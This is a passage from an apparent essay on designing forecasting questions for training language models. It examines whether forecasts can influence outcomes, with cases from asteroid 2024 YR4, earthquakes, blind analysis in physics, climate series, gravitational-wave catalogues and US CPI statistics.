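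The estimated probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth rose for three weeks and then fell sharply within days. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gives 3.1% on 18 February, the highest value NASA had recorded for an object of this size or larger. New observations cut this to 1.5% the next day and 0.28% the day after. The International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004% on 24 February. The European Space Agency calculated its own figures, and its *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) gives a peak of 2.8%. A forecasting question about the peak would therefore have to name the agency.

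As the chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth vanished, its chance of hitting the Moon rose from 1.7% to 3.8% and then 4.3% (Feller, 2026, *NASA rules out chance of lunar asteroid impact in 2032*). The asteroid was by then too faint for telescopes on the ground, but the James Webb Space Telescope found it again on 18 and 26 February 2026. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) uses those images to calculate that it will pass 22,900 ± 800 km from the Moon's centre. The paper also rules out any impact with Earth in the next 100 years.

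These numbers show why an impact probability often rises before it falls. De Wit and colleagues describe the 2032 encounter by a single coordinate. An impact with the Moon requires a value between −260,500 and −257,870 km, a window 2,630 km wide. Before the new images, the estimate was −269,000 km with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. If the error is normal, about 4.2% of the distribution falls inside the window, which agrees with the published figures. Suppose that later observations had left the estimate in place and only reduced the uncertainty:

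| Standard deviation | Probability of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|
| 23,000 km | 4.2% |
| 10,000 km | 6.5% |
| 3,000 km | 0.2% |

Narrowing the distribution at first puts more of its weight near the window. Once the standard deviation is smaller than the distance from the estimate to the window, further narrowing reduces that weight. The Webb images moved the estimate to −280,610 km and cut the standard deviation to 720 km, which put the nearest edge of the window 28 standard deviations away.

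The 3.1% estimate was not necessarily too high. If a hundred asteroids each had a 3% chance of impact, the estimates for about 97 of them would eventually fall to zero, and the rest would rise to 100%. The estimate for Apophis, a much larger asteroid, reached almost 3% in late 2004. A few days later, astronomers ruled out the collision using images taken three months before the asteroid was discovered.

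The asteroid's orbit stayed the same, and only the estimates changed. But the forecast influenced how much astronomers learned, because a dangerous-looking asteroid gets time on the largest telescopes. Micheli and colleagues note that the first proposal to observe it with Webb was made when an impact with Earth still seemed possible. A question about what impact probability NASA would publish the following month would therefore have been less insulated than a question about whether the asteroid would hit.

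### When a forecast could move an asteroid

The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), through which space agencies coordinate their response to such threats, has agreed on thresholds for action. Under its *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat*, the agencies should start planning possible missions when an object larger than 50 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth within 50 years. Preparations on the ground should begin when an object larger than 20 metres has more than a 10% chance of hitting Earth within 20 years. Asteroid 2024 YR4 probably met the first criterion in February 2025, when its estimated width was 40 to 90 metres. *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) found many launch windows and suggested that a spacecraft arriving at about 13.5 km/s could serve as an impactor.

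NASA had already tested the method on 26 September 2022, when it crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one called Didymos. The spacecraft's momentum alone would have shortened the orbit by about 7 minutes. *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact* (Thomas, Naidu and Scheirich, 2023) reports that the orbit shortened by 33 minutes, because debris thrown off by the collision gave the asteroid an extra push. Later observations refined this to 33.24 minutes (*A change of the rotation period of asteroid (65803) Didymos*, 2026). The impact also changed the pair's speed around the Sun, but by only 11.7 millionths of a metre per second (University of Illinois, *NASA’s DART mission changed orbit of asteroid Didymos around sun*, 2026).

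The effect on 2024 YR4 would have been much larger, because it has far less mass than the Didymos pair. A 60-metre sphere of ordinary rock has a mass of about 300 million kilograms. A spacecraft of DART's mass, about 580 kilograms, hitting it at 13.5 km/s would change its speed by about 2.6 cm/s even without help from debris. Over four years that adds up to a displacement of some 3,300 km, and the way orbits respond to a push along the direction of travel could roughly triple it. The Earth's radius is 6,371 km, so one such spacecraft might turn a hit into a miss. (It might also break the asteroid apart.)

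A question about whether an asteroid will hit Earth is insulated only while the forecast is unalarming. When the official probability is far below 1%, nobody will pay for a mission to stop it, and the question is about as insulated as one about an eclipse. If an official forecast reached 50%, governments would have strong reason to launch a mission, and the forecast would help to prevent the impact. Intervention would not make a figure such as NASA's 3.1% wrong, because that figure is the probability of impact if nobody intervenes. The plain question of whether the asteroid will hit has no such condition, so intervention could change its answer.

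A forecast's influence also depends on who makes it. Space agencies calculate orbits from public observations, so a language model's announcement of a 50% chance of impact would not by itself lead them to launch a spacecraft. A training set could keep most asteroid questions and drop those about any object whose published probability of impact is near the thresholds for action.

### The base rate of large earthquakes

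Large natural earthquakes are very well insulated from forecasts, but a forecaster can predict little about them beyond their average rate. The USGS counted 330 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more from 2000 to 2021, or 15 a year, with yearly totals from 7 to 24. The simplest model is a Poisson process, in which earthquakes happen independently at a constant average rate. If the rate is 15 a year, the expected number in 30 days is 15 × 30/365 = 1.23. The probability of none is exp(−1.23), or 0.29, so the probability of at least one is about 71%.

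The model fits the yearly counts quite well. The variance of the counts in a Poisson process equals their mean, and here the variance is about 17 and the mean is 15. The answer also depends on the rate chosen. USGS's *Why are we having so many (or so few) earthquakes* puts the average since about 1900 at 16 a year, which raises the answer to 73%. An older USGS list, *Number of Magnitude 7.0 and Greater Earthquakes per Year, Since 1900*, averages about 25 a year for 1930 to 1954, which would give 87%. Differences in how seismologists assigned magnitudes to early recordings probably explain much of the gap. Even recent counts can differ. One USGS page gives 23 such earthquakes for 2010 and another gives 24, so a question about a yearly total has to name its catalogue, and preferably the date on which to check it.

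### Aftershocks and prospective tests

Earthquakes are not really independent, because each one can trigger others nearby. The standard model of this clustering is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence, or ETAS, in which the rate of earthquakes at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ K · 10^(a(mᵢ − m₀)) / (t − tᵢ + c)^s.

Here μ is a constant background rate (no longer the coefficient of friction), and the sum runs over all past earthquakes. An earthquake of magnitude mᵢ at time tᵢ adds an amount to the rate that grows steeply with its magnitude and decays roughly in inverse proportion to the time since it happened. The smallest magnitude in the model is m₀, and seismologists fit the constants K, a, c and s to past data.

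Clustering hardly changes the probability of a large earthquake somewhere in the world, but it greatly raises the probability of smaller ones in the area of a recent large earthquake. As a rule of thumb, the largest aftershock is on average about 1.2 magnitudes smaller than the main earthquake, and aftershocks become about ten times as common with each magnitude step down. After a magnitude 7 earthquake, the expected number of aftershocks of magnitude m or more is then roughly 10^(5.8 − m). That gives 0.06 aftershocks of magnitude 7 or more, which raises the worldwide 30-day probability from 71% to 73% at most. It gives 0.63 aftershocks of magnitude 6 or more, which means a 47% chance of at least one somewhere in the sequence. In an ordinary month, the chance of a magnitude 6 in the same area might be well under 1%.

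Tests on past data show the same contrast. *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California* (2009) compared daily ETAS forecasts with a Poisson model. ETAS did far better on days with many earthquakes, such as the day of the 1999 Hector Mine earthquake. The Poisson model did better when an earthquake struck after the ETAS rate had decayed to its background level. ETAS also has to be updated after every earthquake to perform at its best, and a forecast issued once a day misses the busiest hours.

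A prospective test is stricter, because forecasters must submit their probabilities before the earthquakes happen. In California, several research groups gave the expected number of earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more in each cell of a map for 2006 to 2010. Lee and colleagues reported in 2011 that 31 such earthquakes followed. One of the most successful forecasts concentrated its probability where small earthquakes had already occurred. The groups had some skill in predicting where earthquakes would happen, but they did not have to predict the dates. Such evidence also accumulates slowly, because a single magnitude 7.2 earthquake and events associated with it accounted for 17 of the 31. A similar experiment began in Italy in August 2009, and *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) discusses the trade-off between how long such an experiment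 runs and how robust its results are. No method has yet reliably predicted the date of a large earthquake that doesn't belong to a sequence already under way.

### Between the computable and the unpredictable

The Brier score gives a simple measure of how much a forecaster can gain from skill on a set of questions. A forecaster who always states the base rate b has an expected score of b(1 − b). One who knows the true probability p of each event has an expected score equal to the mean of p(1 − p). The difference between these scores is the variance of p across the questions.

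The probability p of a magnitude 7 earthquake somewhere in the world moves only between about 0.71 and 0.73 from month to month, so the variance of p is at most 0.0001. Once a model has learned to forecast 71%, more of these questions teach it almost nothing, while random outcomes keep shifting its estimate. Questions about aftershocks are more useful because p varies more. If half the questions ask about a magnitude 6 aftershock where p is 0.47, and half about a magnitude 6 earthquake in a quiet area where p is close to zero, the variance is about 0.055.

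If half the questions about eclipses name a date with an eclipse and half a date without one, p is always 1 or 0 and its variance is 0.25, the largest possible. But a forecaster can get the whole gain by looking up the dates in an almanac. Once a model has learned to do this, all its forecasts for a question earn practically the same reward, so there are no better ones for training to reinforce. Training on such questions can teach a model to calculate or look things up, but not to weigh uncertain evidence.

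The useful questions lie between these extremes, where good evidence exists but does not settle the answer. Sunspots follow a known cycle of about 11 years, and in 2019 an international panel forecast that the current cycle would peak at a smoothed sunspot number of 115 in July 2025. It actually peaked at about 161 in October 2024. Before Comet ISON fell apart near the Sun in 2013, astronomers knew its path very accurately but could not say whether it would break up or become a spectacular sight.

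How much judgement a question requires can depend on its lead time. A month ahead, a forecaster can say little about a geomagnetic storm beyond the base rate for that stage of the solar cycle. Once a cloud of magnetised gas leaves the Sun towards the Earth, forecasters can use its speed to estimate roughly when it will arrive, one to three days later. The direction of its magnetic field largely determines how strong the storm will be, but forecasters usually learn the direction only when the cloud passes a spacecraft, about 15 to 60 minutes before it reaches the Earth. The model therefore needs judgement to answer a question written two days ahead, but can mostly rely on the spacecraft's measurements if the question is written half an hour ahead.

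## Can a forecast influence a scheduled scientific measurement?

Scientists release many measurements on a schedule, and a forecast cannot affect most of the quantities they measure. But the people who analyse the measurements often know what value others expect. How much this matters depends on whether the question is about a fixed natural quantity, such as the mass of a particle or the expansion rate of the universe; the next value in a monitoring series, such as the year's average global temperature; or a count of discoveries, such as the number of known planets around other stars.

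| Type of question | Recent example | Value | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed natural quantity | Magnetic anomaly of the muon | 0.001165920705 | June 2025 |
| Monitoring series | Yearly minimum of Arctic sea ice | 4.60 million km² | 23 September 2026 |
| Count of discoveries | New gravitational-wave events | 161 | May 2026 |

The muon is a heavier relative of the electron and acts as a tiny magnet. Its magnetic anomaly is how far its magnetic strength exceeds the value in the simplest quantum theory. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) reports the figure above, from muons stored in a magnetic ring at Fermilab. A forecast cannot alter the muon, so it could change the answer only by influencing the people who analyse the data.

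### How expectation enters a result

Suppose the true value of a quantity is 10, and a team has made a mistake that shifts its result by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The team knows of a respected forecast of 11. If it gets 11, the result looks right and the team publishes it. If it gets 9, the result looks wrong, so the team searches for the mistake, finds it and publishes 10. The published value is 10.5 on average. If the forecast had been 9, the average would have been 9.5. The forecast can therefore have a large influence without anyone cheating, since raising it by 2 raises the expected published value by 1.

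Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes the historical case that comes closest to a published number changing someone else's measurement. In 1915, Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron that they expected to equal 1, and got 1.02 ± 0.10. The correct value is about 2. The American physicist Samuel Barnett had independently obtained 2.0 and 2.3, but after he heard of their result he repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4.

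The best-known case is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. In 1913 Robert Millikan published a value for the electron's charge that was about 0.6% too low, mainly because he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Richard Feynman told students in 1974 that later values rose gradually because physicists looked harder for errors when a result was far above Millikan's. Feynman gave no figures, and the accepted value seems to have stayed near Millikan's until about 1930, when a different method, based on X-rays, gave a higher one. Millikan's notebooks show that he discarded measurements while claiming to have reported them all, but this is evidence about his own expectations, not his successors'. Jeng thinks some of these exclusions were fraudulent, while *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) allows that faulty equipment may explain others.

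The Particle Data Group, which compiles the properties of particles, provides broader evidence in its plots of how its published values have changed over time. Independent measurements of a constant should scatter randomly around it, but some of these plots show clear trends. For one parameter that describes a difference between matter and antimatter, measurements from before 1973 differ systematically from later ones. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff found that values for the speed of light clustered around one number for years and then jumped to another, often by many times the stated error.

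These patterns do not prove that expectations caused the errors. *Not Normal* (2016) compared pairs of physics measurements and found that they agreed better when their publication dates were close together. Expectations could explain this, but so could shared methods, because two teams that use the same flawed technique will make the same error. The famous examples are also drawn from cases that went wrong, and the Particle Data Group wrote in 1980 that its averages usually change little.

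### Blind analysis

Physicists keep expectations from biasing a result by hiding it from the team analyzing the data. In the example above, someone outside the team adds a secret number, say 3.7, to the data. The team then gets 14.7 or 12.7 and cannot tell which matches the forecast of 11. It can still look for mistakes by comparing data from different days, because the secret number shifts all the data equally and cancels out of the differences. The outsider reveals the 3.7 only after the team has settled every choice and frozen the analysis, and the team subtracts it before publishing. The team may still miss its mistake, but it is as likely to miss one of +1 as one of −1, so the published value averages 10 whatever the forecast was. Teams searching for a rare particle use a variant in which they mask the data where the particle would appear and set their selection rules using the rest.

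Blind analysis can change a result considerably, as it did for William Fairbank's group. The group had measured electric charges of almost exactly one third of the electron's on small niobium spheres, as expected if free quarks existed. When it repeated its calculations with a hidden random offset, the charges came out at 0.189 and 0.253 of the electron's, which fitted no major theory.

The Fermilab team blinded its analysis in two ways. The result depends on how fast the muons' magnetic axes wobble, and Fermilab physicists from outside the collaboration set the clock that timed the wobble without telling the team its exact rate. Five groups then analysed the data, each with its own secret offset in the software. Shortly before the end, they switched to a common offset and compared results, which exposed minor problems in two of the seven analyses that went into the average. Fixing them changed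 the results by a few parts per billion. The team then ruled out further changes and learned the clock's true rate.

Blinding works as well against a published forecast as against the analysts' own hopes, because nobody can adjust an answer towards a target without knowing where the answer is. The muon results fit this. In 2020 theorists published a standard prediction about 2 parts per million below what Fermilab went on to measure. Fermilab's blind results of 2021, 2023 and 2025 all stayed far above it, and in 2025 the theorists raised their prediction by almost the whole difference. (This is not a clean test, since an earlier experiment at Brookhaven had also given a high value, which created an expectation of its own.)

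After the reveal, a team that distrusts its result can still delay publication while it looks for errors, or decide not to publish. The outcome of a question with a deadline would therefore depend on the forecast. Cancelling the question if no result appears doesn't solve this, because questions with surprising results would be cancelled more often. Teams also choose which data to include, though they can do so before the reveal. An "accepted value" depends on the judgment of whoever compiles it, so it is better for a question to name one experiment and one publication.

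### The next value in a series

Human activity drives the rise in carbon dioxide, but a forecast of next month's level has no practical influence on that level. Raising the worldwide concentration by 0.1 parts per million takes about 0.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly what humanity emits in a week. A large false reading would also stand out, because the Scripps Institution of Oceanography and NOAA have run separate measurement programmes side by side at Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1974. UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026) gives their averages for May 2026 as 432.00 and 432.3. An independent station on Tenerife also measured 432.3 that month, according to AEMET's *Record atmospheric CO₂ concentration at the Izaña Observatory in 2026* (2026). However, the answer to whether the May level at Mauna Loa would exceed 432.1 depended on which programme's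 average was used.

People decide whether a measurement series continues. NOAA's budget proposal for 2027 put the observatory's funding at risk, according to Scientific American (2026). Natural events can also interrupt a series. In November 2022, lava cut the observatory's power, and both programmes had to measure temporarily on a neighbouring volcano.

The choice of dataset matters more for sea ice. The National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC) in Colorado calculates ice extent from microwave images, using a fixed procedure and five-day averages. At the US National Ice Center (USNIC), analysts interpret images from many satellites, so their expectations have more room to affect the result. For 2025, NSIDC reported a minimum extent of 4.60 million km² on 10 September, while the USNIC's *Arctic Sea Ice at Minimum and Maximum Extents (2025–2026)* (2026) gives 4.86 million km² on 21–23 September.

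Two sources can rank the same year differently even when they use the same dataset. NASA's *Arctic Sea Ice Reaches 2026 Annual Minimum Extent* (2026) ranks the 2026 minimum as the tenth lowest, tied with three other years, while *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum* (Thoman, 2026) ranks it as the eleventh lowest from the same NSIDC data. They probably treat ties differently, since NSIDC considers values within 40,000 km² of each other equal (NSIDC, *Arctic sea ice record low maximum strikes again*, 2026). A question about the extent in square kilometres avoids this problem.

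### Counting discoveries

A forecast can influence discovery counts more easily, because people decide how hard to look and what to count. For example, detectors in the United States, Italy and Japan search for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space, mostly from colliding black holes. The detectors find three or four events a week while running, according to SciTechDaily's *Astronomers Unveil Record-Breaking Haul of 161 New Black Hole Collisions*, and none while engineers are upgrading them. A forecast of many discoveries could help win funding for a longer run or a better detector, though the effect on the count would take years.

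The number of events also depends on the threshold. In *GWTC-5.0*, the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations (2026) used four programs to search data from April 2024 to January 2025, and these flagged 1,886 candidates. The collaborations counted the 161 candidates that at least one program gave a probability of 50% or more of being a real event. Only 53 passed this test with all four programs, and 104 met a stricter limit on false alarms. In the previous catalogue, 128 candidates passed the looser test and 87 the stricter one, according to *Lurkers at the Threshold* (2026).

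Expectations can directly affect this probability. It is roughly s/(s + n), where s is the rate of real signals as strong as the candidate and n is the rate at which noise produces something similar. If s is 0.8 times n, the probability is 0.44 and the candidate doesn't count. A team that assumed s was 30% higher would calculate 0.51 and count it. Researchers base these rates largely on their own detections, so an outsider's forecast has little influence on them. But reanalysis can still change the count for a past period. It raised the catalogue's count of events up to January 2024 from 218 to 229.

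The rate of events in the previous catalogue gives a good forecast of the new total. That catalogue's 128 events came from about 34 weeks of observation, or 3.8 a week. At that rate, the next run's 42 weeks would yield 158 events, 3 fewer than the published 161. Chance alone would typically cause an error of about 13, so the forecast's accuracy was partly luck.

### Answers known before release

Someone often knows the answer before the official release date. Thoman read the 2026 ice minimum off NSIDC's public data on 17 September, six days before NASA announced it. By early December, temperatures are known for eleven of the twelve months that go into the year's global figure. The gravitational-wave collaborations issued 114 high-significance public alerts during the run and later withdrew 9. Counting the remaining 105 would have given an estimate one above the stricter total of 104, although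 the two lists differ somewhat.

Other answers are secret but can leak. In September 2015, the physicist Lawrence Krauss publicly repeated a rumour of the first gravitational-wave detection, more than four months before the announcement. A forecaster who finds such a leak can get a perfect Brier score even on a question whose outcomes otherwise look equally likely. Training would strongly reinforce the search that found the leak, though the model would learn nothing about forecasting from it. The remedy is to set the forecast date before the decisive data exist, or before the results of a blind analysis are revealed, and to give the model only documents from before that date.

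### The Sea Ice Outlook

Each June, July and August since 2008, research groups have submitted forecasts of September's average Arctic ice extent to the Sea Ice Outlook, well before anyone can look up the answer. The table gives the median forecasts and NSIDC's results in millions of square kilometres, from ARCUS's *Outlook Report* (2018) and the reports for 2019 and 2020.

| Year | June median | July median | August median | Observed |
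|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4.60 | 4.70 | 4.57 | 4.71 |
| 2019 | 4.40 | 4.28 | 4.22 | 4.32 |
| 2020 | 4.33 | 4.36 | 4.30 | 3.92 |

The accuracy of simple baselines varied from year to year. Repeating the previous September's value would have missed by 0.39 in 2019 and 0.40 in 2020, while the June median missed by 0.08 and 0.41. The average September value since 2007, about 4.7, would have been almost exactly right in 2018, but 0.4 too high in 2019 and 0.8 too high in 2020. The groups' August medians were no more accurate than their June medians, missing by 0.21 on average compared with 0.20.

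In 2026, the flat average of 4.7 was more accurate than the median forecast. The median of 18 forecasts made in June was 4.45 on NSIDC's scale, after removing the adjustment that the Met Office's *Briefing on Arctic and Antarctic sea ice* (2026) adds to match a different index. The September average cannot be lower than the month's minimum of 4.60, so the median was at least 0.15 too low.

Julienne Stroeve and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2014 in the Outlook's first six years. The median forecast was accurate when the ice was close to its long-term trend but poor in unusual years, when a forecast would be most useful. More recent models may do better. In 2024 Mitchell Bushuk and colleagues tested 34 of them on the years 2001 to 2020. Using information available on 1 June, the median forecast had a correlation of 0.79 with the ice's departures from its trend. But these tests were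 retrospective, and modellers who already know the outcomes can tune their models to fit them.

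## Are official statistics compiled by a fixed method insulated?

Statistical agencies publish figures on subjects such as prices, jobs and births on dates set months ahead, which makes the figures a convenient source of forecasting questions. But most of these figures measure what people do, and people can react to forecasts. Whether a question is insulated depends on how much a forecast can influence the behaviour the agency measures, the method that turns its observations into a number, and the publication of that number.

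For the US Consumer Price Index (CPI), which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles monthly, the behaviour is shops and landlords setting prices and rents. The method includes the sample of shops and homes, the formula that weights each price by household spending, and the seasonal adjustment, which removes patterns that recur every year. The publication includes the release date, the first published figure and any later revisions.

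A fixed method stops statisticians from changing the formula in response to a forecast, but the forecast can still change the behavior being measured, such as how shops set prices. Forecasts can affect next year's inflation because firms and unions that expect prices to rise by 5% build that into their own prices and wage demands. Central banks also raise interest rates when they forecast high inflation, which can make the forecast self-defeating. By contrast, forecasts can hardly affect the number of babies born in the next six months, because nearly all of the mothers are already pregnant.

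### Asking after the period has closed

The strongest protection is to ask the question after the reference period has closed and before the figure appears. The event is then in the past, so the probability that it happened, e(f) in the notation of the first section, can no longer depend on the forecast f, though the record of the event can still change.

Shops could change their October 2026 prices until the 31st, and the CPI for that month was still unpublished from 1 to 9 November. A forecast published in those nine days could not have altered October prices, however many people read it. On 10 November, BLS reported a seasonally adjusted rise of 0.4%, after 0.6% in September, according to Financial Express' *US inflation surprises markets, core CPI rises more than expected in October* (2026). The same gap for November prices began on 1 December, with the index due on 10 December according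 to AP's *The Federal Reserve updates its interest rate policy* (2026).

The period a statistic covers doesn't always close at the end of the month. The monthly jobs report counts people on payrolls in the pay period that includes the 12th, so for most employers the period for November's figure has already closed by 25 November. The figure for new unemployment benefit claims covers a week ending on Saturday and appears the following Thursday, which leaves only a few days to ask about it after the period closes.

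After the period ends, a forecast could still influence the published figure through the people who supply or process the data. BLS staff can read economists' forecasts, and unlike physicists doing a blind analysis, they can see the result as they work. But the formula leaves them few choices, and they have to publish within days. The people who supply the data also have little discretion, because price collectors and employers copy numbers from price tags and payrolls.

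### What a forecaster can still learn

Once a period has ended, its figure is settled but still uncertain to forecasters, who can narrow the uncertainty with partial data. Economists call this nowcasting. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland publishes a nowcast of US inflation every business day. Knotek and Zaman (2023) describe the model in *A Real-Time Assessment of Inflation Nowcasting at the Cleveland Fed*. It projects that core prices, which exclude food and energy, and food prices will each rise at their own average rate over the past 12 months. It estimates gasoline prices from weekly surveys of filling stations and daily oil prices. It then combines the parts using weights fitted to recent data.

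The table shows the typical error of nowcasts of monthly inflation made on different dates, measured as the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared miss) in percentage points. *Nowcasting US headline and core inflation* tested these nowcasts on September 2000 to June 2015.

| Date of the nowcast | All prices | Core prices |
|---|---|---|
| Day before the month begins | 0.294 | 0.089 |
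| Day 8 | 0.194 | 0.089 |
| Day 15 | 0.159 | 0.087 |
| Day 22 | 0.139 | 0.087 |
| Last day of the month | 0.133 | 0.087 |

The model's error for all prices falls by more than half as gasoline prices become available. Its error for core prices hardly changes, because it receives almost no new information about them. On the last day of the month, a forecaster who repeated the last published rate would have had an error of 0.366 for all prices, nearly three times the model's.

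The Cleveland Fed's nowcast for October 2026 was 0.2%, according to UA.News' *Consumer Price Index rose by 0.4% in October* (2026), and CBS News' *Inflation remained elevated in October, CPI report shows* (2026) gives economists' average forecast as 0.3%. The published figure was 0.4%. BLS rounds to one decimal place, so a published figure of 0.4% or more requires an unrounded rise of at least 0.35%. If the nowcast's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.133 percentage points, the probability of this was about 13%, and the probability of a published figure of exactly 0.2% was 29%. Nowcasts made the day before the month begins have larger errors, and with those errors the same central estimate would have given about 30% for 0.4% or more and 14% for exactly 0.2%.

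A forecaster who used 0.25%, the midpoint between the nowcast and the economists' forecast, would have raised the 13% to 23%. This adjustment is debatable, since Knotek and Zaman found the nowcast more accurate on average than two surveys of professional forecasters. But they also found that errors had grown since the start of the pandemic, which suggests that 13% was too low even without the adjustment. Forecasters therefore have to weigh some evidence on questions like this one, even though the answer already exists.

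### The missing month

A US government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 disrupted both the collection of prices and the publication of the index, as BLS describes in *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*. BLS had already collected September's prices, so it could still publish that month's index, nine days late, on 24 October. It collected no survey prices for October and issued no release for that month. A question about October's inflation written on 1 November 2025 would therefore have met the rule about closed periods but never had an answer.

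BLS still needed October prices as a starting point for November. Its standard procedure fills in a missing price from the movement of similar items in the same month. If it has no prices for similar items, it repeats the last price collected. It had none for October, so it carried September's prices forward and recorded no change in rents. BLS could have estimated the missing prices from their trend, but it rejected this partly because people might have seen an improvised method as manipulation. A change that large would also have required a public comment period.

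Following the fixed method biased the index downward. Rents, including the rent that homeowners would pay for their own homes, make up about a third of the index. If rents were rising by 0.25% a month, recording no change for October made the index about 0.08% too low. The 18 December release gave inflation over the 12 months to November as 2.7%, while economists had expected 3.1%, according to Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report. The missing rent growth could explain about a fifth of that gap. Price collection also started only on 14 November, so discounts late in the month may have had more weight than usual.

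BLS surveys each group of rented homes every six months and normally converts the six-month change into a monthly one. It missed one group in October and would next survey it in April 2026, when it would apply the same conversion to twelve months of growth. With rents rising by 0.25% a month, April's reported rise would be about 0.5%. Anyone who read the method carefully could predict this jump months ahead, and no forecast of it could make BLS change the calculation.

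### Established and feared manipulation

Argentina is a clear modern case of a government falsifying its inflation figures. Part of the government's debt was linked to inflation, so a lower figure saved it money. In January 2007 the government removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at the national statistics institute, INDEC. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected supermarket prices from the internet between October 2007 and March 2011. His indexes roughly matched official inflation in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but in Argentina his rate was nearly three times the official one. The government fined private economists who published higher estimates, and in 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its data. INDEC now warns users to treat its figures for 2007 to 2015 with reservations.

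If officials always reported a third of the true inflation rate, the figures would still be insulated. They stop being insulated when officials choose a number with public expectations in mind. For example, officials who wanted the figure to look believable might report higher inflation if a published forecast were higher. It is hard to know whether Argentine officials did this, but they had enough discretion to do so.

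Nobody has produced evidence for the fear that official statistics in the United States are manipulated. In August 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, after a jobs report showed weak growth in July and large downward revisions to earlier months. He accused her of manipulating the report but gave no evidence, according to Mutikani (2026) in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*. Smith reports in *Donald Trump nominates BLS economist Brett Matsumoto to head agency* that economists across the political spectrum and former commissioners disputed the charge. An ordinary explanation for large revisions is that many employers send in their numbers after the first release.

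The dismissal matters for insulation mainly because it might make later commissioners fear losing the post over a disappointing jobs report. Whether a report disappoints depends partly on what people expected, so a high published forecast could increase the pressure on such a commissioner to soften or delay it. The forecast could then affect the official record even after the reference period has closed. This is hypothetical, and interfering would be hard in practice, because the commissioner is the only political appointee among roughly 2,000 staff and normally sees the results only when they are finished.

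Events since the dismissal are somewhat reassuring. The White House withdrew its first nominee, E.J. Antoni, whose political views had drawn criticism. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a BLS economist since 2015, by 51 votes to 47. BLS has kept publishing unwelcome figures. Core inflation exceeded economists' estimates three months in a row, according to Bloomberg's *US inflation rises 0.4% in Oct* (2026). Two of those reports came out before midterm elections in which the cost of living was a central issue. In early December BLS reported that payrolls had fallen by 6,000 in November, when economists expected a rise of 85,000, and it revised the figures for the two previous months down by a combined 78,000 (Yardeni (2026), in *ECONOMIC WEEK AHEAD*). A few bad reports can't rule out interference, but an agency trying to please the president would publish more favorable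 figures.

Pressure on the record could still grow because so much can depend on one decimal place. Bloomberg reports that Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, said on the morning of the October release that a core rise of 0.3% or more might call for a half-point increase in interest rates instead of the usual quarter point. The published rise was 0.3%. A more ordinary threat is a shortage of money. Smith reports that BLS cut back several parts of its data collection in 2025 and that about a third of its leadership posts were empty in January 2026. Fewer observations make the figures noisier but don't push them towards anyone's forecast.

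### Wording a question to survive revisions and cancellations

A question like "Will US inflation in October exceed 0.3%?" can have several answers or none. The writer has to choose between the seasonally adjusted index and the unadjusted one, between a monthly change and a 12-month change, and between the first published figure and the latest. BLS does not normally revise the unadjusted index, but each year it recalculates the seasonal adjustment for the previous five years. *Nowcasting US headline and core inflation* compares first-published monthly rates with later ones for 2000 to 2014 and finds an average difference of 0.08 percentage points for all prices. Because the rate is published to one decimal place, a revision of that size can easily change the answer.

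Using the 12-month change in the unadjusted index avoids revisions, but it requires the index from a year earlier. Because the October 2025 index is missing, BLS could not publish a 12-month rate for October 2026 either. UA.News reports that the Cleveland Fed had nonetheless projected a rate of 3.7%. The bank used its own nowcast in place of the missing index, according to its *Inflation Nowcasting* (2026). If a question were settled with such a substitute, its answer would be partly a forecast.

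A question writer must also check which survey a figure comes from. BLS issued no jobs report for October 2025. It published that month's payroll numbers, which come from employers, together with November's. But it did not conduct the household survey for October, so that month has no official unemployment rate. A question about October payrolls could be resolved late, but one about unemployment had to be voided. The release that follows a gap can also lack the expected number. In December 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CPI increases in November* (2025), BLS reported a price rise of 0.2% over the two months from September to November instead of the usual monthly change.

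A robust version of the question for November 2026 would read:

> Will the seasonally adjusted one-month change in the Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers, all items, for November 2026 be 0.3% or more, as printed in the first BLS news release that gives it? Later revisions and changes over two or more months do not count. If BLS has not published the one-month figure by 31 January 2027, the question is void.

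The deadline allows for a delay like that of September 2025, and the void rule covers a cancellation. Voiding questions is risky when people withhold results they dislike, but it does little harm after a shutdown, because a budget dispute has nothing to do with whether October's prices rose by 0.2% or 0.4%.

For past questions, a developer can look up what BLS first published in ALFRED, a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis archive that stores economic series as they stood on earlier dates. Its first-published consumer price figures go back to 1972. Today's version of a series would sometimes give the wrong answer to an old question, and it could leak later information if the developer used it as background for the forecast.

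### From births to consumer sentiment

The table ranks six US statistics from best to worst insulated. The order is a judgement based on all three layers, for questions asked as late as possible before the first figure is published.

| Statistic | Time from end of period to first figure | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
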